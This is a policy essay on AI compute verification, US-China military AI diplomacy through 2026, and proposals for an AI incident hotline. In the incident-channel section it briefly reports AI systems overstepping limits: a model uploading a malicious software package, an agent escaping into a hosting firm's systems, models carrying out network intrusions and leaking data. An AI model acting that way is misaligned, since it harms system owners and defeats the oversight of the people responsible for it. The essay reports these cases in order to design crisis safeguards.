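Even imperfect verification can change a leader's decision. Suppose a leader thinks the odds are even that a rival is cheating, and an inspection catches half of all cheats without ever accusing an honest state. Of 100 such rivals, all 50 honest ones and 25 of the cheats would pass. A rival that passes therefore has a 50-in-75 chance of being honest, which is exactly the 2/3 required in the original game. Early detection would also give the restrained side time to respond, reducing the harm from a rival's cheating.

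Satellites can find large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest size they can detect at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because sites that large need unusually large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, whose image classifier found every site above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The paper cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

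Sales records help limit how many AI chips a rival could hide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But ownership records do not show what the chips are computing.

A trusted server can check where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method highly among ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export rules. The method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

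They also rate in-person visits highly, but a determined cheat can stage one. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to replace machines that had already left, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch the equipment on. Video tours are cheaper but easier to fake, because AI can generate the footage. For permanent monitoring, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests cameras and jointly watched gates like those of the START nuclear treaties, and estimates that states could have them ready in under two years. Cameras would show someone adding or removing chips, but not what the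 chips were doing.

An electricity meter gives some idea of how much computing takes place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much work an operator could hide from one. The energy needed for a single operation on an Nvidia A100 chip varied about 25-fold, mostly with the numerical precision of the calculation. An operator can therefore run the declared work with as little electricity as possible and use the savings for hidden work. In the worst case, meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could have done at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster, less precise format. This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule designed to evade detection still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. With the strictest additional checks, including rerunning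 the declared work under known conditions, the upper bound fell to 0.059 times that capacity. These results come from one type of chip, first sold in 2020, and depend on the declared work having really run.

Inspectors could learn more by taking logs from a sample of chips and checking whether they match the training run that the operator declared. Companies already sell chips that can certify which software they are running, but this feature protects cloud customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between these chips and ones that could resist a state able to open them up. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the data connection between a data centre and the outside world, but this would not help inspectors find undeclared data centres.

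Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, but they depend on people being willing to talk, and officers in a secretive armed force are likely to be reluctant. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine these methods with chip and sensor checks to form six largely independent layers, but expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research has advanced considerably.

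### Drones are harder to check than data centres

Nearly all these methods are meant to detect the training of frontier models, which takes thousands of chips running for months. Hatz reports Baker's argument that verification could be about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if it concentrates on chips. But the software that steers a patrol boat or recognises a radar needs far less computing power, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. A treaty on giant data centres could therefore work as intended and still miss most of the weapons that might start a clash at sea.

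Demonstrations are the most obvious option for such weapons. One navy could invite another's officers to watch its boats wait for human approval before firing. The visitors would learn that the boats can wait, but not whether the whole fleet does or whether anyone will change the setting after they leave. They would also want a say in the test. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes this complaint about civilian AI in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. American institutions largely write the standards by which American companies call their models safe, and outsiders learn little about who did the assessment. Dong's complaint is not official policy, but a Chinese admiral would probably object to an American demonstration for the same reason.

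Leaders can pay for better verification tools now, before any agreement exists. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds verification research particularly suitable for rivals to do together. Some of this work has begun. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a team of Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a study of the options. They call for more testing and for talks with the authorities and companies that would have to accept the checks. If rivals develop the tools together, neither side has to trust a device that the other built alone.

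### What acknowledging uncertainty means in practice

Advice to acknowledge uncertainty helps only if it changes what officials write and plan. Intelligence estimates are the easiest place to start. A president who reads "China leads in drone swarms" cannot tell how wrong the claim might be. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more useful civilian estimate, which puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, with 70 per cent confidence. Readers can see from the wide range that they should not adopt a plan that depends on the exact number. Analysts estimating a rival's drones should likewise make their uncertainty clear by separating what they have observed, such as how many drones there are, from what they are guessing, such as whether a person approves each shot. They should also state what evidence would change their minds.

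Military staffs can then test whether their plans still work if the estimate is wrong. They could run the same war game with the rival's AI much better than expected, then much worse, and then with their own AI failing on the first day. Overestimating a rival is dangerous too. A plan that calls for shooting early because the enemy is supposedly faster could start an avoidable war if the enemy's boats are in fact waiting for orders from an admiral.

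A government can also publish its doctrine, including who may authorise an AI system to use force and what its forces will never let such a system do. A rival cannot verify the document, but it can compare it with what the forces do, and the government's own officers and allies will notice if the government breaks its word. Doctrine is less useful when it changes often. The January memorandum orders officials to bring all the Pentagon's existing AI guidance into line with it, so a foreign reader of the older guidance cannot be sure which parts still apply. A government should therefore announce changes to its doctrine as openly as it announced the original.

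Finally, leaders should not promise decisive victory in AI. *The Age of AI* calls the idea of total victory obsolete and recommends defining success as something a country can sustain. Promising permanent dominance gives a rival reason to take risks sooner, before its position gets worse. At home, a president who has promised to stay ahead but cannot measure the lead can never say that the country has done enough.

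## What have rival leaders agreed on military AI so far?

The United States and China have discussed military AI on and off since November 2023. By early December 2026, they had affirmed that people should decide on the use of nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to one senior American official, they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. After each summit, the two governments publish separate summaries, or readouts, which often differ.

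### Biden and Xi, 2023–2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Washington said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve their safety. Beijing listed an AI dialogue among several new or revived exchanges. Neither government's official summary included a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons, which some press reports had predicted before the summit. The leaders also restored high-level contact between their armed forces, which China had cut in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

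The AI talks took place once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's July 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Both sides included complaints in their readouts. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against US restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides announced no joint commitment.

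Asia Society argues that this channel did not survive the change of president mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran it, rather than institutions with technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. This explanation does not account for the two sides' failure to meet again in the eight months before Biden left office. They discussed a second round in August 2024, when Biden's national security adviser visited Beijing, but China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and a US election was approaching.

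The most definite result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, without a second round of talks. Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The two leaders also said that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear pledge covers the decision to use the weapons, but not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. In July 2026 Asia Society still described the pledge as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. But the Geneva channel was dormant and the nuclear talks were suspended, so officials had no regular forum to work out what the pledge required.

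### Trump and Xi, from Busan to Washington

Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and reached a deal on trade. Paul Triolo, writing in DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, describes the main pledge as a promise to avoid steps that the other side would see as major escalations, especially American export controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths. Beijing's readout listed AI among promising areas for cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases. The White House's summary of the deal covered trade and did not mention military AI.

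By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, AI had become a more urgent subject. Lizzi Lee, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, attributes this partly to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for denying them access, but then began to worry that American companies would have such tools while Chinese telecom and logistics networks remained exposed.

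Beijing announced a new government dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the May summit, but Washington had issued no parallel statement as of July, according to Asia Society. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

Plans for the first session were still unsettled in early September. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to police themselves and share information. Washington also planned to complain about alleged Chinese distillation, the copying of American models by training other models on their answers. Weapons were not among the reported topics.

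Trump and Xi publicly contradicted each other on 24 September, the day they met in Washington. Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi then said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

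Their governments nevertheless announced more than they had after any earlier summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House fact sheet, which provided for a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel between the two governments for SI incidents. Nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. This time Beijing and Washington both announced the channel. They also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

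The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The new name could cause trouble because the Trump administration uses it to mean AI in general, while most specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Under the specialists' definition, an agreement about superintelligence would not apply to any drone now in service.

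### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Reports on the summit describe the leaders' meeting but don't mention a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the dialogue met by November as planned.

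Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes opening remarks about their friendship, trade, farm purchases and Iran. The military pledge became public a day later, when Bessent described it in an interview with CNBC. He said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he put the pledge differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These quotations are from *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story.

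News coverage has not included a written text of this pledge from either government. Foreign reporters could have overlooked a sentence in a Chinese readout, but for now the pledge rests on Bessent's spoken account. The omission is noticeable because the White House published another Shenzhen agreement, the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), on its website the same day.

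Trump's own account was vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed how to define them. The site is a secondary source for the interview, so the exact wording is uncertain. Trump may have been talking about AI in general and Bessent about its military use. Still, Trump's statement that he and Xi did not discuss definitions makes it harder to believe they settled a precise military rule. Xi called for joint work on AI risks and human control at the Shenzhen meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which fits Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

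### What do "major" and "involved" leave open?

Bessent's versions differ in scope. The first covers "any" military decision that SI makes, which would include a decision to fire a warning shot from a patrol boat. The others cover only "major" actions or operations, and the last applies only to the launch. A state could comply with the last version by having an officer launch an attack and then letting the weapons select every target. The table applies the narrowest version to four invented cases, two from the earlier example of a collision near a disputed reef.

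| Action | Is it a "major" operation? | Is a human "involved"? |
|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed boat that has lost contact with shore fires back at warning shots. | Probably not, though it could start a war | Only the admiral who approved its rules months earlier |
| Software recommends jamming a rival's coastal radars, and a commander agrees within a minute. | Unclear. Nobody is hurt, but one radar may feed a missile-warning network. | Yes, even if the commander checked nothing |
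| An officer sends 300 drones against an air base, and each drone picks its own targets. | Yes | Yes at the launch, but not in the choice of targets |
| An AI agent enters a rival's command network during what it takes to be an exercise. | Perhaps not, since nobody planned an operation | Someone started the agent but did not choose the network |

The pledge is clearest in the third case, but it also changes the least there, because an officer would order such an attack anyway. It is weakest in the first and last cases, which resemble the accidents that people fear most. A government could also argue that its forces already comply, whatever they do now. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

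The Lima pledge is easier to interpret because its subject is narrower. The meaning of "nuclear weapon" is clear, and very few people in either country may authorise the use of one. But nobody has agreed on the threshold for a "major" operation, and a state that launches one has a strong incentive to call it minor. The two leaders could remove part of this ambiguity by listing actions that always count as major, such as firing on a crewed ship or attacking a network that carries nuclear orders.

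### Why do trade officials lead the talks?

Bessent leads on AI largely because he already led on trade. Trump had put him in charge of the trade negotiations that the AI dialogue grew out of, according to Asia Society, which also notes his long-standing interest in AI. Chen names He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade with the United States, as Bessent's likely counterpart. The other candidate to lead the Chinese side was Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates technology policy and sits on the Communist Party's top committee.

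This arrangement makes some sense because Bessent can reach Trump directly, whereas the Geneva officials had to work through several layers of government. But the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and Asia Society expects his small staff to be stretched. It sees the State Department's arms control bureau as the natural place to handle questions of escalation and strategic stability. Trade negotiators also have other priorities. A Chinese delegation could offer progress on AI incidents in return for easier access to chips, and an American one could drop the subject to secure soybean sales.

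Asia Society's main complaint is that in both the US and China, the people who understand advanced models are not the people with authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. Its nearest Chinese equivalent is a network of institutes that does not collectively test models. The analysis therefore predicts that the process will take at least a year or two and start with dangers both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and help for makers of biological weapons. It was written by governance specialists and may overrate the importance of institutional structure, since Biden and Xi reached the Lima pledge with the same gaps in place.

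But none of the likely participants Chen names comes from a defence ministry or an armed force, which is a serious problem for a promise about military operations. According to Asia Society, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, follows commercial AI through its own science and technology commission and reports its findings to its superiors separately. China's commerce and foreign ministries can attend talks but cannot direct the PLA.

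The two militaries have separate contacts. Their defence ministers agreed to set up channels for defusing incidents shortly after the 2025 Busan summit, and at the September 2026 summit the two sides promised faster work on crisis communications. Neither announcement included AI in that work. Xi chairs the commission that commands the PLA, and Trump is commander-in-chief, so each could order his forces to follow the Shenzhen pledge without waiting for the trade officials. A published order would be better evidence of commitment than another summit statement, because officers would have to train and plan by it.

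### What the unofficial dialogue has proposed

American and Chinese experts began discussing military AI several years before their governments did. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial (Track II) dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Its first leaders were John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In the early rounds, participants discussed placing some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons, keeping such weapons under human supervision, and developing international norms for them. In 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms, and they have since discussed crises that an AI-enabled military system might set off.

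Five years of meetings produced a glossary, a modest but useful result, because American and Chinese officers who define "autonomous" differently could sign the same agreement without realizing they had made different commitments. The next edition could usefully define "major" and "involved".

It is hard to show that either government adopted the group's ideas. The Lima pledge resembles what the group's members had been discussing, but the United States had already declared in 2022 that a human would remain part of every decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue could therefore have influenced China's half of the pledge more than America's. Shared members or similar wording would not prove this, since officials in both countries had their own reasons to want people in charge of nuclear weapons.

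There is better evidence that unofficial contacts carry messages. Chen reports that Craig Mundie, who co-chairs an unofficial US–China AI dialogue, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals before the September summit. A go-between lets a government suggest an idea and disown it if the other side rejects it. But Mundie has no power to commit anyone, and Beijing may find it hard to tell which of his suggestions come from the White House.

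### Do other rivals talk about military AI?

The United States and Russia have no known official dialogue on military AI. They began strategic stability talks in 2021 that might have covered new technologies, but the United States suspended them after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. New START, the last treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026.

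A possible opening came in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin. Their joint declaration promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, objects that this dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. The passages he quotes do not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, also found no arms-control commitments in the declaration, but they note that China has long resisted formal nuclear discussions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. If the three countries do meet, AI in warning and launch systems would fit the subject well, and the Lima pledge would be an obvious commitment to ask Putin to join.

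India and Pakistan have no publicly known talks on military AI either. They fought for four days in May 2025, and both used drones heavily. Their existing agreements require them to exchange lists of nuclear facilities every January and to warn each other of ballistic missile tests. These agreements predate modern AI and do not cover drones. Pakistan has raised the dangers of military AI at the United Nations, where it can appeal to other governments without having to negotiate with India.

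China and India talk regularly about their disputed border, and in October 2024 they agreed on how both armies would patrol some contested stretches. There is no public sign that they discuss AI. They could probably add AI to existing military meetings more easily than start a new forum. They could begin, for instance, by telling each other where their uncrewed systems patrol and what those systems may do when they lose contact.

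### Are the talks worth having?

Sceptics can point out that, since Geneva, China has used talks on AI to protest against export controls, and the United States has planned to use them to complain about distillation. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers argue that they cannot judge a model's safety without access to it, which American officials can easily hear as a request for valuable technology. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls anyway.

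None of the agreements provides for penalties or inspections. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI. China's support for rules is less consistent than Xi's speeches suggest. Around the start of September it signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed text that, according to Chen, discourages AI-specific regulation.

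Former officials who favour talks make the smaller claim that each side learns something from them. Kissinger and Allison, who had both served in government, proposed private talks between Biden and Xi partly for this reason. In August 2026, Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, took part in a meeting in Beijing where officials and experts discussed guardrails. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that the Chinese side had expressed concern that the United States might not regulate its most advanced models enough. This is useful information for Americans who think of China as the reckless competitor.

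The sceptics are right that talks have not restrained either country's forces, and a government can learn a rival's talking points without learning its plans. But ending the talks would not resolve the export-control dispute or make the promises easier to enforce. The main drawback of continuing them is the time they take from officials, unless leaders treat a vague pledge as a reason to relax precautions at home.

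Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Trade will take up some of their attention, because they have not finalised their planned tariff cuts and their truce expires on 10 January. The Shenzhen pledge needs much less work than the tariffs. Each government could publish the same sentence in English and Chinese and name a military officer to answer questions about it.

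## Do hotlines and other confidence-building measures work between rivals?

The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals' conduct easier to understand without limiting their forces. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures for decades, with some success. Similar US-Chinese arrangements have often failed in a crisis, partly because Beijing suspects they mainly protect American patrols near its coast.

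### The Cold War record

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach John F. Kennedy. The following June, their governments agreed to set up a hotline. It carried typed messages instead of speech, which gave translators time to work and meant leaders didn't have to answer immediately. Operators at both ends tested it every hour.

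The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first used in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and US carriers launched aircraft to help it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken these for an American attack on Egypt. Lyndon Johnson explained over the hotline where the aircraft were going, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, passed the message to Cairo. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to Syria. The hotline could clear up a misunderstanding but not settle a real dispute. Leaders could also use it to lie. When Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops,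 although those troops had just killed its leader.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for American and Soviet ships' captains. Warships from the two navies had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, signal their intentions, and not aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review the latest incidents.

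Serious incidents between American and Soviet ships and aircraft became much rarer after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. In 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success for arms control, and gave much of the credit to its modest aims and to the naval officers who ran it with little publicity. It was less effective during crises and disputes. Soviet ships practised attacks on American carriers during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, and in February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

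Washington and Moscow also agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every test of a long-range missile from land or submarine, including the launch and impact areas. Russia said it would keep giving this notice even after it suspended New START in 2023. But a warning helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the radar crews never got the message, and Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase from which he could have authorised a nuclear strike. Some specialists doubt that he came close to doing so.

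The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is a 1971 US–Soviet agreement. Each side had to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems.

### Why do calls to Beijing go unanswered?

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing there. A hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998, but American officials called their Chinese contacts for hours without an answer. China held the crew for 11 days while the governments argued over the wording of an American letter of regret.

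On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defense secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. Its defense ministry said the American use of force had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

One explanation is that a Chinese officer who answers the hotline may have no authority to say anything until the party leadership has settled on a position. China also withholds contact to show displeasure, as it did after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

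The third reason is that China and the United States disagree about what such channels do. China objects to American patrols near its coast, and its officials suspect that crisis channels make these patrols safer and therefore more frequent. American officials have compared this view to a fear of giving seat belts to speeding drivers. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said that the way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

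The suspicion is reasonable in principle, but refusing to talk did not reduce the patrols, which continued through the 15 months after Pelosi's visit when high-level contact was suspended. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, and reported fewer in the year after the leaders restored contact. These are one side's figures, and Xi may have wanted calmer relations for other reasons.

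The Soviet and American navies each sailed close to the other's coast, so both benefited from rules, but Chinese warships rarely patrol off California. This may help explain why, as CNAS notes, US–China air and naval incidents continued after agreements on safe encounters in 1998 and 2014. Uncrewed vessels could give China more reason to want rules, because a misfire by a Chinese boat could harm China's plans as much as a misfire by an American one could harm Washington's. CNAS also cites a 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, proposed confidence-building measures for military AI modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement.

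Contact between the US and Chinese armed forces has sometimes worked. In October 2020 Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart to tell him that no attack was coming, because American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared one. Confidence-building measures can also limit the damage from clashes they fail to prevent. China and India's border agreements did not stop their troops from fighting in 2020, but both sides generally avoided firearms, in keeping with the agreements, and CNAS thinks this probably saved lives.

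### What measures have experts proposed for military AI?

CNAS offers one of the fullest lists of confidence-building measures. The table matches five of its proposals, some of which other experts share, to the ways military AI could draw rivals into war.

| Measure | Route to war it could interrupt | How |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | A rival takes an error for an order | The operator explains before the rival responds |
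| Marking or signalling uncrewed vehicles | A rival takes a machine's manoeuvre for a captain's decision | Lights, paint or a radio signal show that software is steering |
| Agreed zones | Machines trade fire too fast for people, or set each other off | The machines do not meet |
| Sharing of test methods | A system misidentifies what it sees | Fewer badly tested systems enter service |
| Rules for encounters | A machine follows instructions that do not fit the situation | Programmers on both sides build in the same right of way |

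Rules for encounters are the most promising of these measures, because each side can see whether the other follows them. A navy can watch whether a rival's boat gives way, even though it cannot read the boat's code. In the hypothetical collision near a disputed reef, each navigation program predicted that the other vessel would turn, and a shared rule would have prevented that.

CNAS also suggests that states could declare that their autonomous vessels will fire only if fired on first. If every state did this, no machine would start a fight. But the boat at the reef would have complied with that rule, because it classified warning shots as an attack. The rule would have to define what counts as being under fire, and perhaps require a boat to retreat first. States may also abandon rules that put their weapons at a disadvantage. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves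 to follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships, and their captains soon attacked without warning.

Marking is easier to fake. A state could put an "uncrewed" signal on a crewed ship to get it closer, or switch the signal off. CNAS adds that even operators have misunderstood how autonomous their own systems were, so a foreign crew could easily misread a signal. An accurate signal could do harm too, because a captain may be more willing to shoot at a boat if he knows nobody is aboard.

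Agreed zones would be most useful around disputed reefs and borders, but they are also hardest to negotiate there, because a government that keeps its drones out of waters it claims may seem to be giving up the claim. Zones are more realistic along a civilian air route or in an existing demilitarised area.

A drawback of sharing test methods is that, if it works, the rival gets more reliable weapons. CNAS proposes describing the testing process without revealing technical details, which would reduce both this problem and the benefit of sharing. A leader has to decide whether a rival's reliable drones are more dangerous than its erratic ones. Before a war, the erratic drones are probably more dangerous, because a malfunction can start the fighting.

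These measures do little about a president's greater willingness to take risks when no crew is at stake. They also would not calm a state that believes its rival can find its hidden missiles, though prompt notice could help if an AI agent strayed into that state's launch network.

### How would an AI incident channel work?

The channel's designers would first have to decide what counts as an incident. Including every software fault would fill the channel with trivial reports, while including only incidents involving the most advanced models would leave out most drones. A sensible threshold would be an unauthorised or mistaken act by an AI system that affects the other country or its forces and could look like an attack. The boat that fired at the reef would qualify, as would a repeat of the 2026 test in which a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, if a Chinese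 telecom company installed the package.

Other cases are less clear. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent has described an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. An official in Beijing who found the leak might suspect espionage, even though nobody attacked anything. A message during office hours would probably be enough. A commentary from Tsinghua University cites the reported escape of an OpenAI agent into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as a reason for sustained communication. Under this threshold, that escape would count only if it affected Chinese systems.

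The governments have not published a definition of the incidents the channel covers, and their texts use different terms. The American text that Lonergan quotes covers "SI incidents". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers "AI incidents" and has one sentence on the channel. Before the September summit, Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). In October he told Axios that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological threats. In November he described the channel as a way to give prompt notice of serious incidents involving each country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. A runaway language model fits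 all of these descriptions, but a patrol boat with simple navigation software may not fit the November one.

The two governments also have to decide who may send and receive messages. Bessent discussed the channel with He Lifeng, China's vice premier for trade, and Fudan University's commentary cites an advantage of using the trade teams, which is that they already meet fairly often. Regular meetings help with planning, but a duty officer has to be available to handle a collision at three in the morning. For the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. With a similar mismatch in an emergency, a diplomat might be asked whether a model is still running and be unable to answer.

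Each side therefore needs a centre that is open day and night, with an engineer and a military officer on call. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up such centres for nuclear notices, and the United States and Russia extended their use to cyber incidents in 2013. The duty officer should be able to send a first notice without waiting for a minister. To get around the problem of authority on the Chinese side, the receiving centre could automatically confirm that a message has arrived, on the understanding that this commits nobody to a reply.

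Speed matters too, although machines can act before people can send a message. At the reef, A's boat fires at minute 3, before anyone could have typed a warning. A's regional commander jams B's radars at minute 10, and a message at minute 5 might have prevented that if someone at A's headquarters already understood what had happened. Governments should therefore send a first notice within minutes, even if many facts are missing, and correct it later. Incidents involving AI agents on computer networks may take much longer to discover. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed the fourth of its models' intrusions weeks after the first three. A government can't tell a rival about an incident that a company hasn't noticed or reported, so it would need to require companies to report such incidents quickly.

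The receiver also has to know that a message is real, especially now that software can imitate a minister's voice. On the 1963 hotline, operators encrypted text with keys on paper tape, so neither government had to reveal its own secret codes. Each government delivered its tapes through its embassy in the other's capital. A modern channel could use digital signatures with keys that officials exchange in person, and a second route for confirming urgent messages. A named person should sign each message, so that an AI agent inside a government network cannot send one by itself.

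A state should have to admit as little as possible. After the 2001 collision, the dispute over an apology helped keep 24 Americans on Hainan. The channel's rules could specify that a notice is not an admission of fault. In the reef case, this message might be enough: "Our uncrewed boat has lost contact after a collision. We did not order it to fire. It may fire again if approached. Please stay five kilometres away. We are sending a ship to disable it and will write again in 20 minutes." B's admiral would learn what he needs to keep his crews safe, but nothing about the boat's software or why it failed.

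Both sides could also agree to hold fire briefly after a notice, unless attacked again, and to let each other watch the recovery of the vessel. A fuller report could follow within days. Officers and engineers could then review the incidents and change the rules at a yearly meeting like the one under the 1972 agreement.

None of these details is public for the September channel. Bessent gave no start date in November and did not explain how either government would handle an alert. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit, does not mention the channel.

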